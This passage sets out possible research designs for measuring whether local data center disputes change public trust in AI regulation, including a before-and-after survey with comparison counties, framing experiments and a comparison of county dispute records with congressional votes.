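The best study would interview people before a developer announces a data center and again a year later, and do the same in similar places with no project. Researchers could then calculate

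$$\text{effect} = (\text{change near the project}) - (\text{change elsewhere}),$$

which removes national trends such as bad publicity about AI. To detect a five-point shift reliably, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, assuming a moderate correlation between a person's answers in the two interviews. They would have to start in many counties, since nobody knows in advance where developers will go.

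That study still couldn't separate the effect of unfairness from the effects of noise and bills. An experiment could do so by varying how the council made its decision, keeping the costs the same, and measuring trust in an AI safety agency that had no part in the decision. If people who read about a secret deal trusted that agency less, distrust of the council's decision would have spread to the regulator. A second experiment could test Masley's fear that a moratorium uses up the demand for regulation by telling half the participants that their state has just paused data centers, then asking everyone whether Congress should require safety tests for AI models.

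Votes would be better evidence than survey answers. Miklian's records list which counties have had disputes and when. Once a serious safety bill reaches the floor, researchers could compare those records with how the members of Congress who represent those counties vote. They could look in particular for members who support a moratorium in their district but vote against model testing in Congress.
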